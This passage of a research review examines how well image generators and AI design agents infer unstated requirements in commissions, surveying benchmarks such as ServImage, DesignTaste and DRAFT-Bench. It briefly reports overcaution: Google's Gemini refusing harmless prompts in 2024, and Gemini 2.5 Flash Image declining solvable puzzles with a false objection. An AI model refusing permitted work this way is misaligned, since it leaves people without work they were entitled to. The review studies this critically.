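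- Some pairs should differ in a fact that doesn't matter, such as the name of the hospital, and the mural should then stay much the same.

Without the last condition, a system could pass by reacting to everything. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), a test of implied meaning for language models, makes the same point with "Can you pass the salt?", which is a request for salt both indoors and outdoors.

Testers can also make the context harder to find. The file might name the ward, contain only a photograph of the corridor with a sign in it, or be empty until the system asks. If the ward is mentioned early in a long conversation, the test also checks whether the system still uses that information twenty messages later. The system may not have learned to do this. *Non-Markov Multi-Round Conversational Image Generation with History-Conditioned MLLMs* (2026) points out that in ordinary training conversations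 the latest picture holds nearly all the useful information, so a model can ignore the earlier history and still do well.

### Published tests that come close

As of December 2026, no published test of image generators seems to keep the wording of a commission fixed while changing the client or occasion, though several tests use part of this design.

*Commonsense-T2I Challenge* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested image generators on 150 pairs of prompts, such as "a lightbulb without electricity" and "a lightbulb with electricity". A generator scored on that pair only if the first bulb was unlit and the second lit, and a picture that fitted both descriptions didn't count. DALL-E 3 scored 48.92 per cent and Stable Diffusion XL 24.92 per cent. A system that ignored the difference between the prompts could get at most about 25 per cent, though Stable Diffusion XL's score doesn't prove that it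 ignored the difference. Both systems are now old. The prompts in each pair also differ in wording, and none came from a real commission.

Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, varied the situation on a much larger scale. They had four openly available models picture 92 occupations with no setting, in a setting that suited the job, and in an unrelated one, for 66,240 images in all. Typical clothes and tools mostly remained even in the unrelated settings, while the composition of the scene and the camera framing changed most. This is worrying for commissions because it suggests that a new context may change the background and leave the subject alone. But the study doesn't measure whether the details that remain suit the new setting. A white coat is plainly wrong on a doctor out jogging, but a user who asks for a dancer in a supermarket may want the person to still look like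 a dancer.

*DRInQ* comes closest to testing the same wording in different contexts, though it tests language models and doesn't use pictures. Each of its 300 questions appears in several situations. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father asks his daughter while she is gaming, but a confession when a panicked student asks classmates. The model picks the implied meaning from five options, and most of the wrong options are correct answers for other situations. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88 per cent and the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Arai and Ren also score each item separately, so a high score wouldn't show that a model had understood the same question correctly in every situation.

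*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) puts a word with two meanings in a pair of contexts and turns the model's internal numbers for that word into a picture for each context. A pair succeeds only if both pictures show the intended object. Three of the four models succeeded on 15 of 20 words, and the other averaged 12.5. When the context described an object without naming it, the best model succeeded on only 8 of 30 pairs. So these models seem to find it easier to choose between known meanings than to work out something unnamed, which is what a commission mostly requires. Even when a model's internal numbers reflect the intended meaning, its finished picture may not be good.

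### What other designs can show

Paired tests take a lot of work to write, and researchers mostly use other designs. We can compare them by imagining each one applied to the jungle of grinning animals on the palliative corridor.

A requirement checklist would probably pass it. The test set in *ImageRSI* (2026) gives each request 2 to 18 statements that someone can check by looking at the picture. Language models helped draft the lists, and the process removed requirements that the request didn't support. That filtering is sensible, but it would probably remove "nothing that grins", because the hospital didn't mention grinning in its email. An expert who knew the ward could add it, but the list would then contain one expert's reading of the job, and a muralist with the better idea of painting the ceiling would fail.

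Checklists are good at catching work that is complete but wrong. In *DRAFT-Bench*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave two AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) design jobs with scripted client feedback. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. Every scored run on the core jobs got full marks for delivering readable files of the right kind, but an AI judge checking the content flagged at least one broken requirement in 13 of Astra's 32 jobs and 5 of Claude's 28.

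Matching works to briefs would catch a mistake like the jungle mural. Assessors see the mural and a list of wards and say which ward it is for, much as the partners did in the drawing experiment. They don't need to agree on taste, and the score expected from guessing is known. The test's weakness is that it favours obvious work. A mural with PALLIATIVE CARE painted across it in large letters would match perfectly but be a bad mural. Fan and colleagues had a small version of this problem and excluded the sketches that contained writing.

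A matching test can also work in reverse, by showing a model a finished design and asking it to infer what the user wanted it for. Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) include such a task in *Graphic-Design-Bench*. It tests how well a model reads a design, but not whether the model could have made a suitable one. They set aside how far good design depends on a particular brand and context, which they call an open problem for the whole field.

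The test closest to a commission's purpose is blind acceptance, in which the real client sees the works without knowing who made them and says which they would approve and pay for. The ward manager knows things that were never written down, and would immediately reject the jungle. But clients also accept work because a deadline is close. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) describes the design brief as a kind of contract, and some clients may feel bound to accept work that meets the contract but not their intent. Approval also comes before the mural has had any effect on patients, so it is weak evidence that the work serves its purpose. It is also expensive to collect. Pan and Wang report no acceptance rate, because no independent professional had judged the work.

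The number of revisions is easy to count but hard to interpret. There may be few because the first version was right or because the client gave up, and many because client and artist were working out the problem together, as the designers of the Dutch train bins did. Generators make another version almost free, so people will ask for more. It can also be unclear whether a revision succeeded. In one *DRAFT-Bench* job, the brief called for five packages once the client had picked a direction. The client picked a direction and asked for a different shade of lime. Astra changed the shade on its two-package sample, while Claude delivered all five packages. Both had also been instructed to make only the requested change, so either could be right.

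### Does the system notice what is missing?

A good muralist who gets the hospital's email writes back to ask which ward it is. In the equation, the answer changes the probability of cartoons from 0.67 to either 0.82 or 0.18, depending on the ward. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) applies this principle to image systems that keep an explicit record of what is uncertain and ask about it.

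Researchers usually test this by simulating the client. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a language model plays a user who has a complete description of the wanted picture, answers only what the system asks, and otherwise has no preference. Pan and Wang did something similar with 40 invented enquiries. Each enquiry had seven pieces of information to find, four of them critical, and the system could get at most eight replies. On the 39 cases that both systems completed, Astra succeeded in 36 and Claude in 34. So current systems can ask good questions when that is their task. But Pan and Wang didn't connect these enquiries to the design jobs, so we don't know whether the answers would have led to better work. A simulated client with a finished picture in mind is also much easier to serve than the person with the truck driver.

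Noticing that a brief is faulty takes more than filling in a form. In a roughly analogous test from software, *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested AI agents on reviewing specifications, the documents that describe what a program should do. Omissions were the most common fault, at 58 per cent, and the one the agents handled worst, satisfying 22.8 per cent of the criteria. The agents were better at spotting ambiguities and contradictions in the text. A mural brief that never mentions the dying patients is faulty because of an omission.

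*DRAFT-Bench* contains a faulty brief more or less by accident. In one job, the scripted client refers to earlier versions of a display stand and a gift box that were missing from both systems' files. Both systems stopped and asked what the client meant. This seems sensible, but no professional has confirmed that stopping was right.

A test that uses faulty briefs also needs sound ones, because otherwise a system could score well by objecting to everything. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) gave generators 720 solvable arrangement puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image returned no picture for 39 of them. In one case it objected that red squares couldn't all be in one column without also all being in one row, which is false because squares stacked vertically share a column but not a row. Google's newer models almost never did this. The test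 should again use pairs, each with a faulty brief and a nearly identical sound one, and give credit only if the system queries the first and carries out the second.

### How a good score can mislead

Assessors can easily mistake polish for fit. Generators produce smooth, well-lit pictures, and an assessor who likes a picture may also rate it as suitable. Swapping the murals between wards helps separate the two qualities. Suppose a generator's two murals each score 9 out of 10 in the right ward and 8 in the wrong one, while a muralist's each score 7 and 3. The generator's murals score higher in the right wards, but they lose only one point when swapped, while the muralist's lose four. The muralist's work is therefore more closely fitted to the ward, though the hospital might still prefer to buy the generator's prettier pair.

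Selecting among a system's outputs can invalidate even a paired test. Suppose the system that ignores the ward and paints cartoons half the time makes four murals for each ward, and someone who knows the wards picks the best. The chance of finding a suitable mural for a given ward is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, and the chance of succeeding in both wards is about 88 per cent, though only the person choosing understood the commission. Human artists discard sketches too, so a fair test lets each maker choose its own work and shows assessors one work from each. Averaging over several attempts, as Fu and colleagues did, also works.

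A system's training data may also include the test. Benchmarks such as *DRAFT-Bench* publish their briefs online, where developers collect training data, and *Graphic-Design-Bench* uses templates from a commercial design site. A system that has memorized the winning poster for a festival can reproduce its good design decisions without understanding the brief. Testers can avoid this by writing new briefs. As an extra check, they can change one decisive fact in an old brief, because a system relying on memorized work will tend to give the old answer.

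The assessors are usually not the client. In *DRInQ*, GPT-4o wrote each situation to carry a particular meaning, and Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five readers agreed. In the final set, which deliberately favours hard cases, the meaning readers agreed on matched the intended one only 67 per cent of the time. Readers can therefore agree with each other and still miss what a writer meant, although in this case GPT-4o may have written the situations poorly. Automated judges are even further removed from the client and make their own errors on commissioned work. When the real client isn't available, the assessors should at least have the client's full file and know the kind of place the work is for.

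### What would count as evidence

It is best to decide what a result would mean before seeing any results, since almost any score can look impressive or damning afterwards. The table covers only functional understanding.

| Result | Counts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| On new paired briefs, the system's own chosen works suit both situations about as often as those of competent artists with the same files | For | Luck and a fixed style can't produce this |
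| Works change with facts that matter and stay put when irrelevant facts change | For | The system has picked out the relevant context |
| The system queries faulty briefs and gets on with sound ones | For | It has compared the brief with the needs of the job |
| Clients who don't know the maker accept AI works as often as artists' works, on jobs that turn on unstated facts | For | The client knows the context best |
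| About half of single works fit, but no more than a quarter of pairs | Against | A system that ignores context can do as well |
| The system has the decisive fact and still makes the usual work, though it can make the right one when told to | Against | The fault lies in the inference and not in the drawing |
| The work meets every stated requirement | Neither | This shows that the system follows instructions |
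| Strangers prefer the AI work, or can't tell that AI made it | Neither | They may be judging polish |
| The work fits after a person has picked it from many | Neither | The person may have supplied the understanding |
| The client asks for few revisions | Neither | The client may have settled for less |
| The system fails when it had no way of learning the decisive fact | Neither | An artist would have failed too |

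## Do image generators grasp what a request implies as well as what it says?

Until recently, image generators had trouble drawing simple arrangements, such as a bench beside a tree. This complicates every test of whether they grasp implied meaning, because a wrong picture can come from a bad inference or from bad drawing.

### Relations, counts and negation

In 2022, image generators were so bad at drawing what a request said that it was hard to judge whether they grasped what it implied. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to draw 15 basic relations, such as one object on top of another. The 169 people who judged the images found that about 22 per cent matched the request. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tried 14 deliberately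 difficult prompts, with ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, and none produced ten.

Current systems handle simple scenes well. GenEval, a 2023 test, checks whether the requested objects appear in the right colours and positions, and in the right number when only a few are requested. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 out of 1 to about 0.90. In the larger test by Liang and colleagues, GPT-Image-2, the model behind OpenAI's Images 2.0, scored 0.97 out of 1 on checklists for prompts with spatial relations, and the same for prompts that assign a colour or material to a particular object.

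Image generators are less reliable at counting. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) had people judge five openly available models on 27 kinds of difficulty. Four of the five put colours on the right objects at least 93 per cent of the time, but none of them produced a correct picture on the counting prompts. The commercial systems that Abdoli and colleagues tested count better but still make mistakes. For a prompt describing four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8, only FLUX.2 drew that sequence cleanly. Hunyuan Image 3.0 drew three boys, numbered the blocks 5/4, 2/5 and 8/6, and put splashes in the water although no one had reached it yet.

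Negation probably matters more for commissions, since clients are often surest about what they don't want. The models Hayes and colleagues tested got 18 to 46 per cent of the negation prompts right. Liang and colleagues name negation and counting as the weakest abilities of every system they tested in 2026, including the best.

One of Liang and colleagues' examples of an ignored instruction is doubtful, though. The prompt asks for a white tennis ball, and GPT-Image-2 drew the usual yellow-green one. They conclude that the model's knowledge of tennis balls overrode the request, but the prompt also asks for "yellow felt fibers visible". A careful illustrator would have asked about the contradiction, and a hurried one might well have drawn a yellow ball too.

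Hu and colleagues looked for tasks that the best systems still fail. Their 801 prompts include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and 23 dice that add up to 131. An automated judge first checks easy conditions, such as whether the picture shows any dice, and a picture that fails one of these scores zero. For most of the hard conditions, software then marks up the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die, and a program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of tasks on which the picture meets every hard condition.

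Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest of the image generators at 23.9, ahead of GPT-Image-2.5 at 14.9. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts, so the low scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. The trend across OpenAI's models is more informative, with the four from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5 scoring 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9.

### When the client doesn't mean it literally

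A hospital manager who wants a corridor to feel "like a deep breath" is describing a mood, not requesting a painting of lungs. Linguists call the thing described the tenor (here, the corridor) and the thing it is compared to the vehicle (the breath). An illustrator usually draws the tenor and lets the vehicle affect how it looks.

Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, tested whether generators do this. They gave five systems 193 sentences in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, with an instruction to use the figurative meaning as guidance. One sentence in the study reads "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", which calls for an oddly shaped island and no dragon. An automated judge, GPT-5.5, then answered four multiple-choice questions about each picture, each worth 0 to 3 points:

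- *t*: is the tenor there?
- *v*: does the vehicle stay out of the picture as an object?
- *s*: does the scene make sense?
- *m*: does the figurative meaning come across?

The total is a weighted average out of 100:

score = 100 × (0.3*t* + 0.3*v* + 0.2*s* + 0.2*m*) / 3

All five systems averaged between 77 and 80, but a picture can score 80 with full marks on three questions and only 1 out of 3 for the vehicle. One picture for a sentence comparing a sunset to wine got that score with a wine glass in the foreground. More than 70 per cent of the pictures got full marks on each of the other three questions, but only 33.6 per cent did on the vehicle question, where 57.9 per cent got 0 or 1. The judge seems reliable enough, since its scores for 30 pictures had a correlation of 0.94 with those of 12 human raters.

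An ordinary checklist misses this mistake. Ma and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write questions from the bare sentences, without telling it which words were figurative, and 168 of 200 pictures got a perfect score. The sentence mentions a dragon, so including a dragon raises the picture's score. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.04).

The model's age made little difference. DALL-E 2, from 2022, got full marks on the vehicle question for 32.3 per cent of its pictures, and GPT-Image-2, from 2026, for 33.2 per cent. Either generators have made no progress on this in four years or the test can't detect their progress. The second explanation deserves some weight because DALL-E 2 scored about as well as the newer systems on the other questions too, even though it learned mainly from English captions and about three-quarters of the sentences weren't in English.

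*Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) found the same mistake with a cruder but more objective method. The researchers picked 80 kinds of object that standard detection software can recognise, had language models write similes around them, and kept the 1,576 sentences that other language models rated highest. They counted how often the software found the simile's vehicle, the thing used for comparison, in the picture. A picture of a man eating bread "as hard as stone", for example, should contain no stone.

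In tests, five openly available models drew the vehicle, the thing a figurative sentence compares its subject to, in 30 to 61 per cent of their pictures. The more clearly a picture showed the vehicle, the worse people tended to think it fitted its sentence, based on ratings of 500 of these pictures.

Qwen-Image, the only one of the five models that uses a language model as its text encoder, did worst. This counts against the expectation that language models will fix the problem, though a text encoder can do its job without deciding which of the nouns in a prompt belong in the picture.

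Sometimes a metaphor's vehicle does belong in the picture, since advertisers and editorial illustrators often draw metaphors on purpose. For *Blending Concepts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,500 examples from Pinterest, including a cigarette with a shadow shaped like a handgun. Each example has a conceptual prompt, which names the two things in the metaphor and the message, and a descriptive prompt, which describes how the picture should look. Eleven generators made images from both kinds of prompt, and an automated judge answered multiple-choice questions about the results.

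GPT Image 1.5 did best on the conceptual prompts, scoring 85.4 per cent overall. The judge found the right message in 97.6 per cent of its pictures, but this is less impressive because the prompt states the message. The generator combined the two things in the intended way in 78.1 per cent of the pictures.

Across all eleven generators, the hardest metaphors were those that leave out one of the two things being compared, such as a lamp with a tree where the bulb should be. The viewer has to work out what is missing. The judge recognised this structure in only 18.9 per cent of the pictures that called for it. In most of the others, the generator had merged the two things or drawn them both. This looks like the same error as the wine glass in front of the sunset, since in both cases the generator draws whatever the prompt names.

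If a prompt compares a sunset to wine, the picture probably needs a wine glass when it is for a wine merchant, but not when it is for a novelist. Ma and colleagues always count it as a mistake to show the thing a metaphor compares its subject to, while Chen and colleagues mostly want both to be recognisable. Both tests fix in advance which kind of picture is right, so neither shows whether a generator can work out from the job which kind is needed.

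### Facts and customs the prompt leaves out

A request can also depend on something the client takes for granted. Yuwei Niu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 prompts of this kind for *WISE*, including one for the plant often given on Mother's Day. Scores rose when they replaced the prompts with direct ones, such as a request for a carnation, so the models could evidently draw some of the things they had failed to identify. R2I-Bench, another 2025 test, takes a similar approach to commonsense, mathematical, logical and causal inferences.

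People don't always agree on what a prompt implies. The *Commonsense-T2I* test includes a prompt about a sundae "left alone for several hours", and Fu and colleagues expect the image to show melted ice cream. Hayes and colleagues object that the prompt never specifies that the sundae is outside on a hot day. Fu and colleagues have the stronger argument, because ice cream melts indoors too, but a test of implied requirements will always contain some items that people can dispute in this way.

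*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves less room for argument about whether a picture is right, because it mostly tests one fact at a time. For example, a picture of a convex lens focusing parallel rays is right only if the rays obey the laws of optics. The test has 1,622 cases of this sort and 550 that are more open-ended. It showed notable gaps in existing generators' knowledge.

The automated judge also needs notes on the relevant facts. Its accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues removed them, and even with the notes it caught only about 80 per cent of the errors that people had marked in the single-fact cases. Yu and colleagues also divide subjective and fast-changing topics less finely, because they rarely have one stable answer. Much of what a muralist has to infer about a ward is probably subjective in this way.

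The world-knowledge prompts in *GenOlympiad* are even harder. Nano Banana 2, the best image generator on them, got a strict score of 13.9, and GPT-Image-2.5 got 6.8. Some of these prompts require live information, such as the current air quality, which a generator without web search can't look up.

The best systems score only slightly lower on prompts with cultural content. On the checklists of Liang and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.94 on these prompts and 0.97 overall, while the open model FLUX.2-dev scored 0.84 and 0.93. But a prompt can involve a culture and still spell everything out. One of their prompts specifies five mariachi musicians and names the instruments, including a vihuela and a guitarrón, and GPT-Image-2 still mixed up or dropped some of them. A real client might mention only a mariachi band and expect the artist to know what its members play.

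The best-known failure of historical accuracy had a different cause. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for German soldiers of 1943 got some pictures of Black and Asian people in period uniform. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want that range, but the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range is clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

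Google attributes the inaccurate pictures of soldiers to a rule it had added, not to the model's ignorance of the German army. Its post gives no figures, and the word "tuning" doesn't make clear whether Google retrained the model or added words to users' prompts. The post is also the company's own account of an embarrassing mistake. But even if that account is complete, the system failed to understand the context. A human illustrator with a standing instruction to vary the people in their pictures would have realised that it didn't apply to Hitler's army.

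### What changed when someone spelled it out

Stating the implied requirement outright helps to separate failures to infer from failures to draw, and several of these studies tried it.

| Test and measure | What the new prompt added | Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: keeping the vehicle out (0 to 3) | What to draw and what only to suggest | GPT-Image-2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
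| Chen and colleagues: matching details of the metaphor (%) | What the picture should look like | GPT Image 1.5 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
| The same | The same | FLUX.2-dev | 63.9 | 88.9 |
| Hu and colleagues: tasks that need a calculation (strict score) | A language model's rewrite | GPT-Image-2.5 | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| The same: world knowledge | The same | GPT-Image-2.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| The same: spatial and 3D reasoning | The same | GPT-Image-2.5 | 18.4 | 12.5 |

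The first row is the clearest case of failure to infer. A language model read each sentence, identified the tenor and vehicle, and told the generator to convey the vehicle only through qualities such as colour, light and shape. The wine glass disappeared and the sunset turned crimson. Ma and colleagues also tried a general warning not to turn poetic language into extra objects, but it had almost no effect on the vehicle score. The generators could draw the right picture, but only when the prompt identified which noun to leave out.

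Repeated attempts gave similar evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave each failed simile up to five more tries with the same prompt, and kept the first picture without the vehicle, Qwen-Image's error rate fell from 61 to 24 per cent. The model could therefore often produce a picture without the vehicle, though detection software chose which picture to keep. Wang and colleagues point out that a missing vehicle doesn't prove that the picture conveys the simile. For example, a picture of a man eating ordinary soft bread would pass this test.

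The metaphor results are harder to interpret. Descriptive prompts raised the overall score of GPT Image 1.5 by only 3.1 points, versus 11.3 for FLUX.2-dev and 16.6 for OmniGen2, a weaker open model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the strongest generators can already work out how to compose a metaphor without a descriptive prompt.

That may be right, but the questions about details ask whether the picture matches the original advertisement or illustration, which the conceptual prompt doesn't describe. A generator therefore loses marks for a picture based on a different good idea. Part of the improvement on those questions comes simply from telling the generator what the original shows. But GPT Image 1.5 got slightly worse at combining the two things in the intended way, falling from 78.1 to 72.9 per cent, although the judge's answers also agree least with people's on this question.

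In the *GenOlympiad* experiment, rewriting prompts with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's overall strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain was on tasks that need a calculation, presumably because the language model can, for example, choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and leave the generator to draw them. Rewriting didn't help on spatial tasks, which suggests that the generator's difficulty there is in drawing. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for rewriting prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1, so a longer prompt evidently isn't enough, and the rewriter has to work out something useful.

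A generator can also work out for itself some of what a request implies. Liang and colleagues tested Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 with and without a reasoning step before drawing. Reasoning raised its checklist score on cultural prompts from 0.86 to 0.94 but left its score on spatial prompts at 0.95. A second model, SenseNova-U1, gained only 0.02 on the cultural checklists and scored slightly lower with reasoning when a judge rated the same pictures as a whole.

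### How far the sceptics are right

Conwell and Ullman concluded in 2022 that image generators didn't yet grasp even basic relations. A broader version of this view holds that generators reproduce the visual patterns that go with words without grasping what a sentence means. This view predicts the mistake of drawing a metaphor's vehicle, because the word "wine" usually goes with pictures of wine, whatever its role in the sentence. It also fits the generators' trouble with metaphors that leave something out and the apparent lack of progress since DALL-E 2.

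The usual reply is that these errors shrink as language models take over the interpretation. The rewriting results and the effect of reasoning on HunyuanImage's cultural score support this. So does a test in which Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a language model, draw the pictures by coding a web page. Its strict score was 40.5, compared with 23.9 for the best image generator. On world knowledge it scored 27.5, compared with 13.9 for the best image generator, though it had internet access. Its pictures were less attractive, but it had clearly inferred more of what the prompts required.

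However, including a language model isn't enough. DALL-E 3 normally uses one to rewrite the user's prompt, but only 35.4 per cent of its pictures got full marks for keeping the vehicle out, barely more than for DALL-E 2. The large improvement came only when Ma and colleagues gave a language model the specific task of separating tenor from vehicle.

The sceptics seem largely right about the part of the system that draws, but they seem to underestimate how much a good language model can infer from a sentence. Whether this helps a client depends on whether the system makes the inference without being told to, since a manager who asks for a corridor "like a deep breath" won't add instructions for interpreting the metaphor.

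Most of the inferences in these tests also rest on general knowledge, such as the association of carnations with Mother's Day. Choosing the right mural for a hospital corridor requires specific knowledge of which ward the corridor leads to.

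## How does AI work compare with professional work on real design briefs?

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in those tests. Four other tests draw on professional practice: paid design orders, award-winning works, freelance projects and commercial templates. Their main results seem to conflict. The best image generator produced acceptable work on seven in ten paid design jobs, and one system outscored award-winning posters, but the best AI agent matched the professional on fewer than one in six freelance projects.

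### Work that a client might pay for

For *ServImage*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,070 design jobs that clients paid for on two Chinese crowdsourcing platforms between 2018 and 2025, under contracts worth about $295,000 in total. Some of the briefs are tiny, such as a request for a white background on an ID photo. Another client, who sold a car headrest called the Anrui Collar, wanted a poster for more than 300 shops that would make drivers want the headrest and would stress health, safety and comfort.

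The team ran 16 image generators on the jobs and got about 33,000 images. Two trained annotators independently judged whether the client would have approved and paid for each image. A third settled their disagreements. The table gives the acceptance rate, the percentage of jobs that passed, for five of the systems.

| System | All jobs | Portraits | Products | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.5 | 25.5 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
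| GPT-Image-1 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 41.8 |
| Kling-v2 | 40.2 | 63.1 | 29.2 | 36.7 |
| GPT-Image-1-Mini | 32.4 | 1.5 | 57.1 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 25.0 | 9.6 | 28.4 | 32.4 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro earned 82.7 per cent of the available money from 70.5 per cent of the jobs, mainly because its worst category, portraits, also paid the least. Portraits paid $56 on average, compared with $327 for products (logos, packaging and product posters) and $380 for digital work (web banners, illustrations, mascots and the like).

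It isn't clear why the best system did so badly on portraits. Kling-v2, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, did far better on them and far worse on everything else. GPT-Image-1-Mini almost never succeeded with a portrait, though it did slightly better than the larger GPT-Image-1 on products. It would be surprising if a difference that size came from how well the two systems understood their clients.

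Such a pattern could arise if the AI refused to alter a customer's face or produced a face that no longer looked like the customer, but the published results don't separate these causes.

The annotators weren't the clients, and they often disagreed with each other. On a sample of 2,000 images, two annotators' verdicts matched 67.9 per cent of the time. Annotators accepted about a third of all the images, and two people accepting a third at random would agree about 55 per cent of the time. Any single verdict is therefore unreliable, but averages over a thousand jobs are steadier. The gap between 70.5 and 25.0 per cent probably reflects a real difference, though a gap of two or three points may not.

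Ji and colleagues also didn't ask the annotators to judge the designers' own work, which real clients had paid for, in some cases perhaps after several rounds of changes. Nano Banana Pro is already level with the designers on product images if the annotators would have rejected one in seven of the designers' images, but well behind if they would have accepted nearly all of them. The systems tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

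### What the rejected images got wrong

GPT-5-mini, a language model, scored the images in three further ways. "Baseline requirements fulfilment" is the share of the brief's stated requirements that the work meets, and "visual execution quality" covers sharpness, realism, looks and lettering. The third score, "commercial necessity satisfaction", measures consistency, which means whether an edit left the rest of a photograph alone or whether the images in a set share a style and palette. It doesn't measure fit to the client's purpose, though its name suggests it does. More than half of the jobs called for a single new image, and those jobs don't get this third score.

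Among the 21,557 rejected images, the lowest score was most often for meeting requirements (53.8 per cent), followed by consistency (22.1 per cent). Accepted and rejected images had nearly the same average score for aesthetics, at 4.14 and 4.15 out of 5 respectively.

This method can't identify designs that fail at their purpose, because none of the scores measures that. A headrest poster that met every listed requirement but made nobody want a headrest would still end up under lettering, clarity or some other heading. One of the team's examples, a photograph of someone in a professional grey outfit, met all the stated requirements and scored 4 out of 5 each for clarity, realism and aesthetics. A tie-breaking rule filed it under clarity, but the annotators may have rejected it for a quite different reason.

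Unmet requirements don't explain the annotators' verdicts very well either. Accepted images met about 70 per cent of the listed requirements on average, and rejected images about 56 per cent, so annotators often accepted work that missed nearly a third of them.

Some of the points probably didn't belong on the list. The headrest client wrote that festive decorations, such as those for the Spring Festival, could be added where appropriate. The automatically extracted list made them a requirement, and the generators received this list along with the brief. A designer who sensibly left out Lunar New Year lanterns because they would look odd in a shop in July would have lost a mark.

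### Generators against award winners

The designers on those platforms were doing everyday work, some of it for less than $100. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard by comparing six image generators with 100 winners of a poster award for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 303 winners of the ADC Annual Awards, an international competition whose categories range from packaging to photography.

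The original briefs weren't available, so a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, reconstructed a brief for each work from the winning image and public information about it, leaving out how the winner looked. One of these briefs consists only of a request for a poster that announces the 2025 swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal, gets people to take part, presents the parade as a collective swim, and makes clear that swimmers need a ticket.

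The same language model then scored each image out of 10 on five qualities, with no information about who had made it. The table shows scores for two of these qualities. "Theme" is short for thematic expression, or how coherently the work conveys its subject or mood.

| | Posters: theme | Posters: originality | ADC: theme | ADC: originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners | 8.04 | 7.72 | 8.13 | 8.02 |
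| ArtArk | 8.27 | 7.14 | 8.36 | 7.58 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 8.09 | 6.36 | 8.40 | 7.40 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 8.02 | 6.29 | 8.40 | 7.33 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 7.99 | 6.54 | 8.16 | 7.24 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 7.92 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 7.07 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.83 | 6.53 |

Two of the six systems beat the winners on theme for posters, and five did for the ADC works. All six scored below the winners on originality in both sets. On a weighted total out of 100, only ArtArk beat the winners, with 79.6 against 78.3 for posters and 80.7 against 80.3 for the ADC works. Originality makes up 30 per cent of that total. ArtArk would lose its lead if originality counted for more than about 43 per cent on posters, or 36 per cent on the ADC works.

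The benchmark's code and data are in a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests but doesn't prove that the researchers have a tie to ArtArk, the system that came first. Without ArtArk, no system beats the winners on the total in either set.

The theme scores for posters are weak evidence of whether a system understood its brief, because the judge's instructions were to assess each poster's own idea, not its compliance with the brief. A poster could leave out the ticket and the collective swim without lowering its theme score. For the ADC works, the judge had to consider whether the design was a plausible response to the subject, audience and use, but could mark a work down only for a clear contradiction or a visible practical fault. The ADC figures are therefore some evidence that generators can produce designs suited to a stated purpose, though the standard was lenient.

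All six systems scored higher than the award-winning poster for the Vienna swim, with scores between 69.5 and 82.5 against its 67.0. None of them had a date to put on the poster, because Chen and colleagues had the language model leave out schedules unless the schedule defined the task, and told the generators not to invent dates. An organiser could easily add a date, but it would be harder to make up for not knowing other things the original designer may have known, such as where the posters would hang and who had come the year before.

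The winners were also at a disadvantage because the judge saw only the first image on each award page, which could be a detail or a single frame of a film, while every generator made an image to stand on its own. The systems' biggest leads came in categories where a still image shows the least. In interactive design, five of the six systems beat the winners by roughly 7 to 10 points out of 100, though on only four tasks. In packaging and illustration, which had more than 30 tasks each and suit a still image better, all six trailed. Photography doesn't fit this explanation, since four systems scored slightly higher than the winners there.

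### When the job is a whole project

Clients often need more than a picture. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most from Upwork, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and audio. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent got the brief and the input files and had to return finished work.

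Three evaluators then compared the agent's work on each project with what the professional had delivered, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI version as at least as good. The team had tried detailed scoring lists but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

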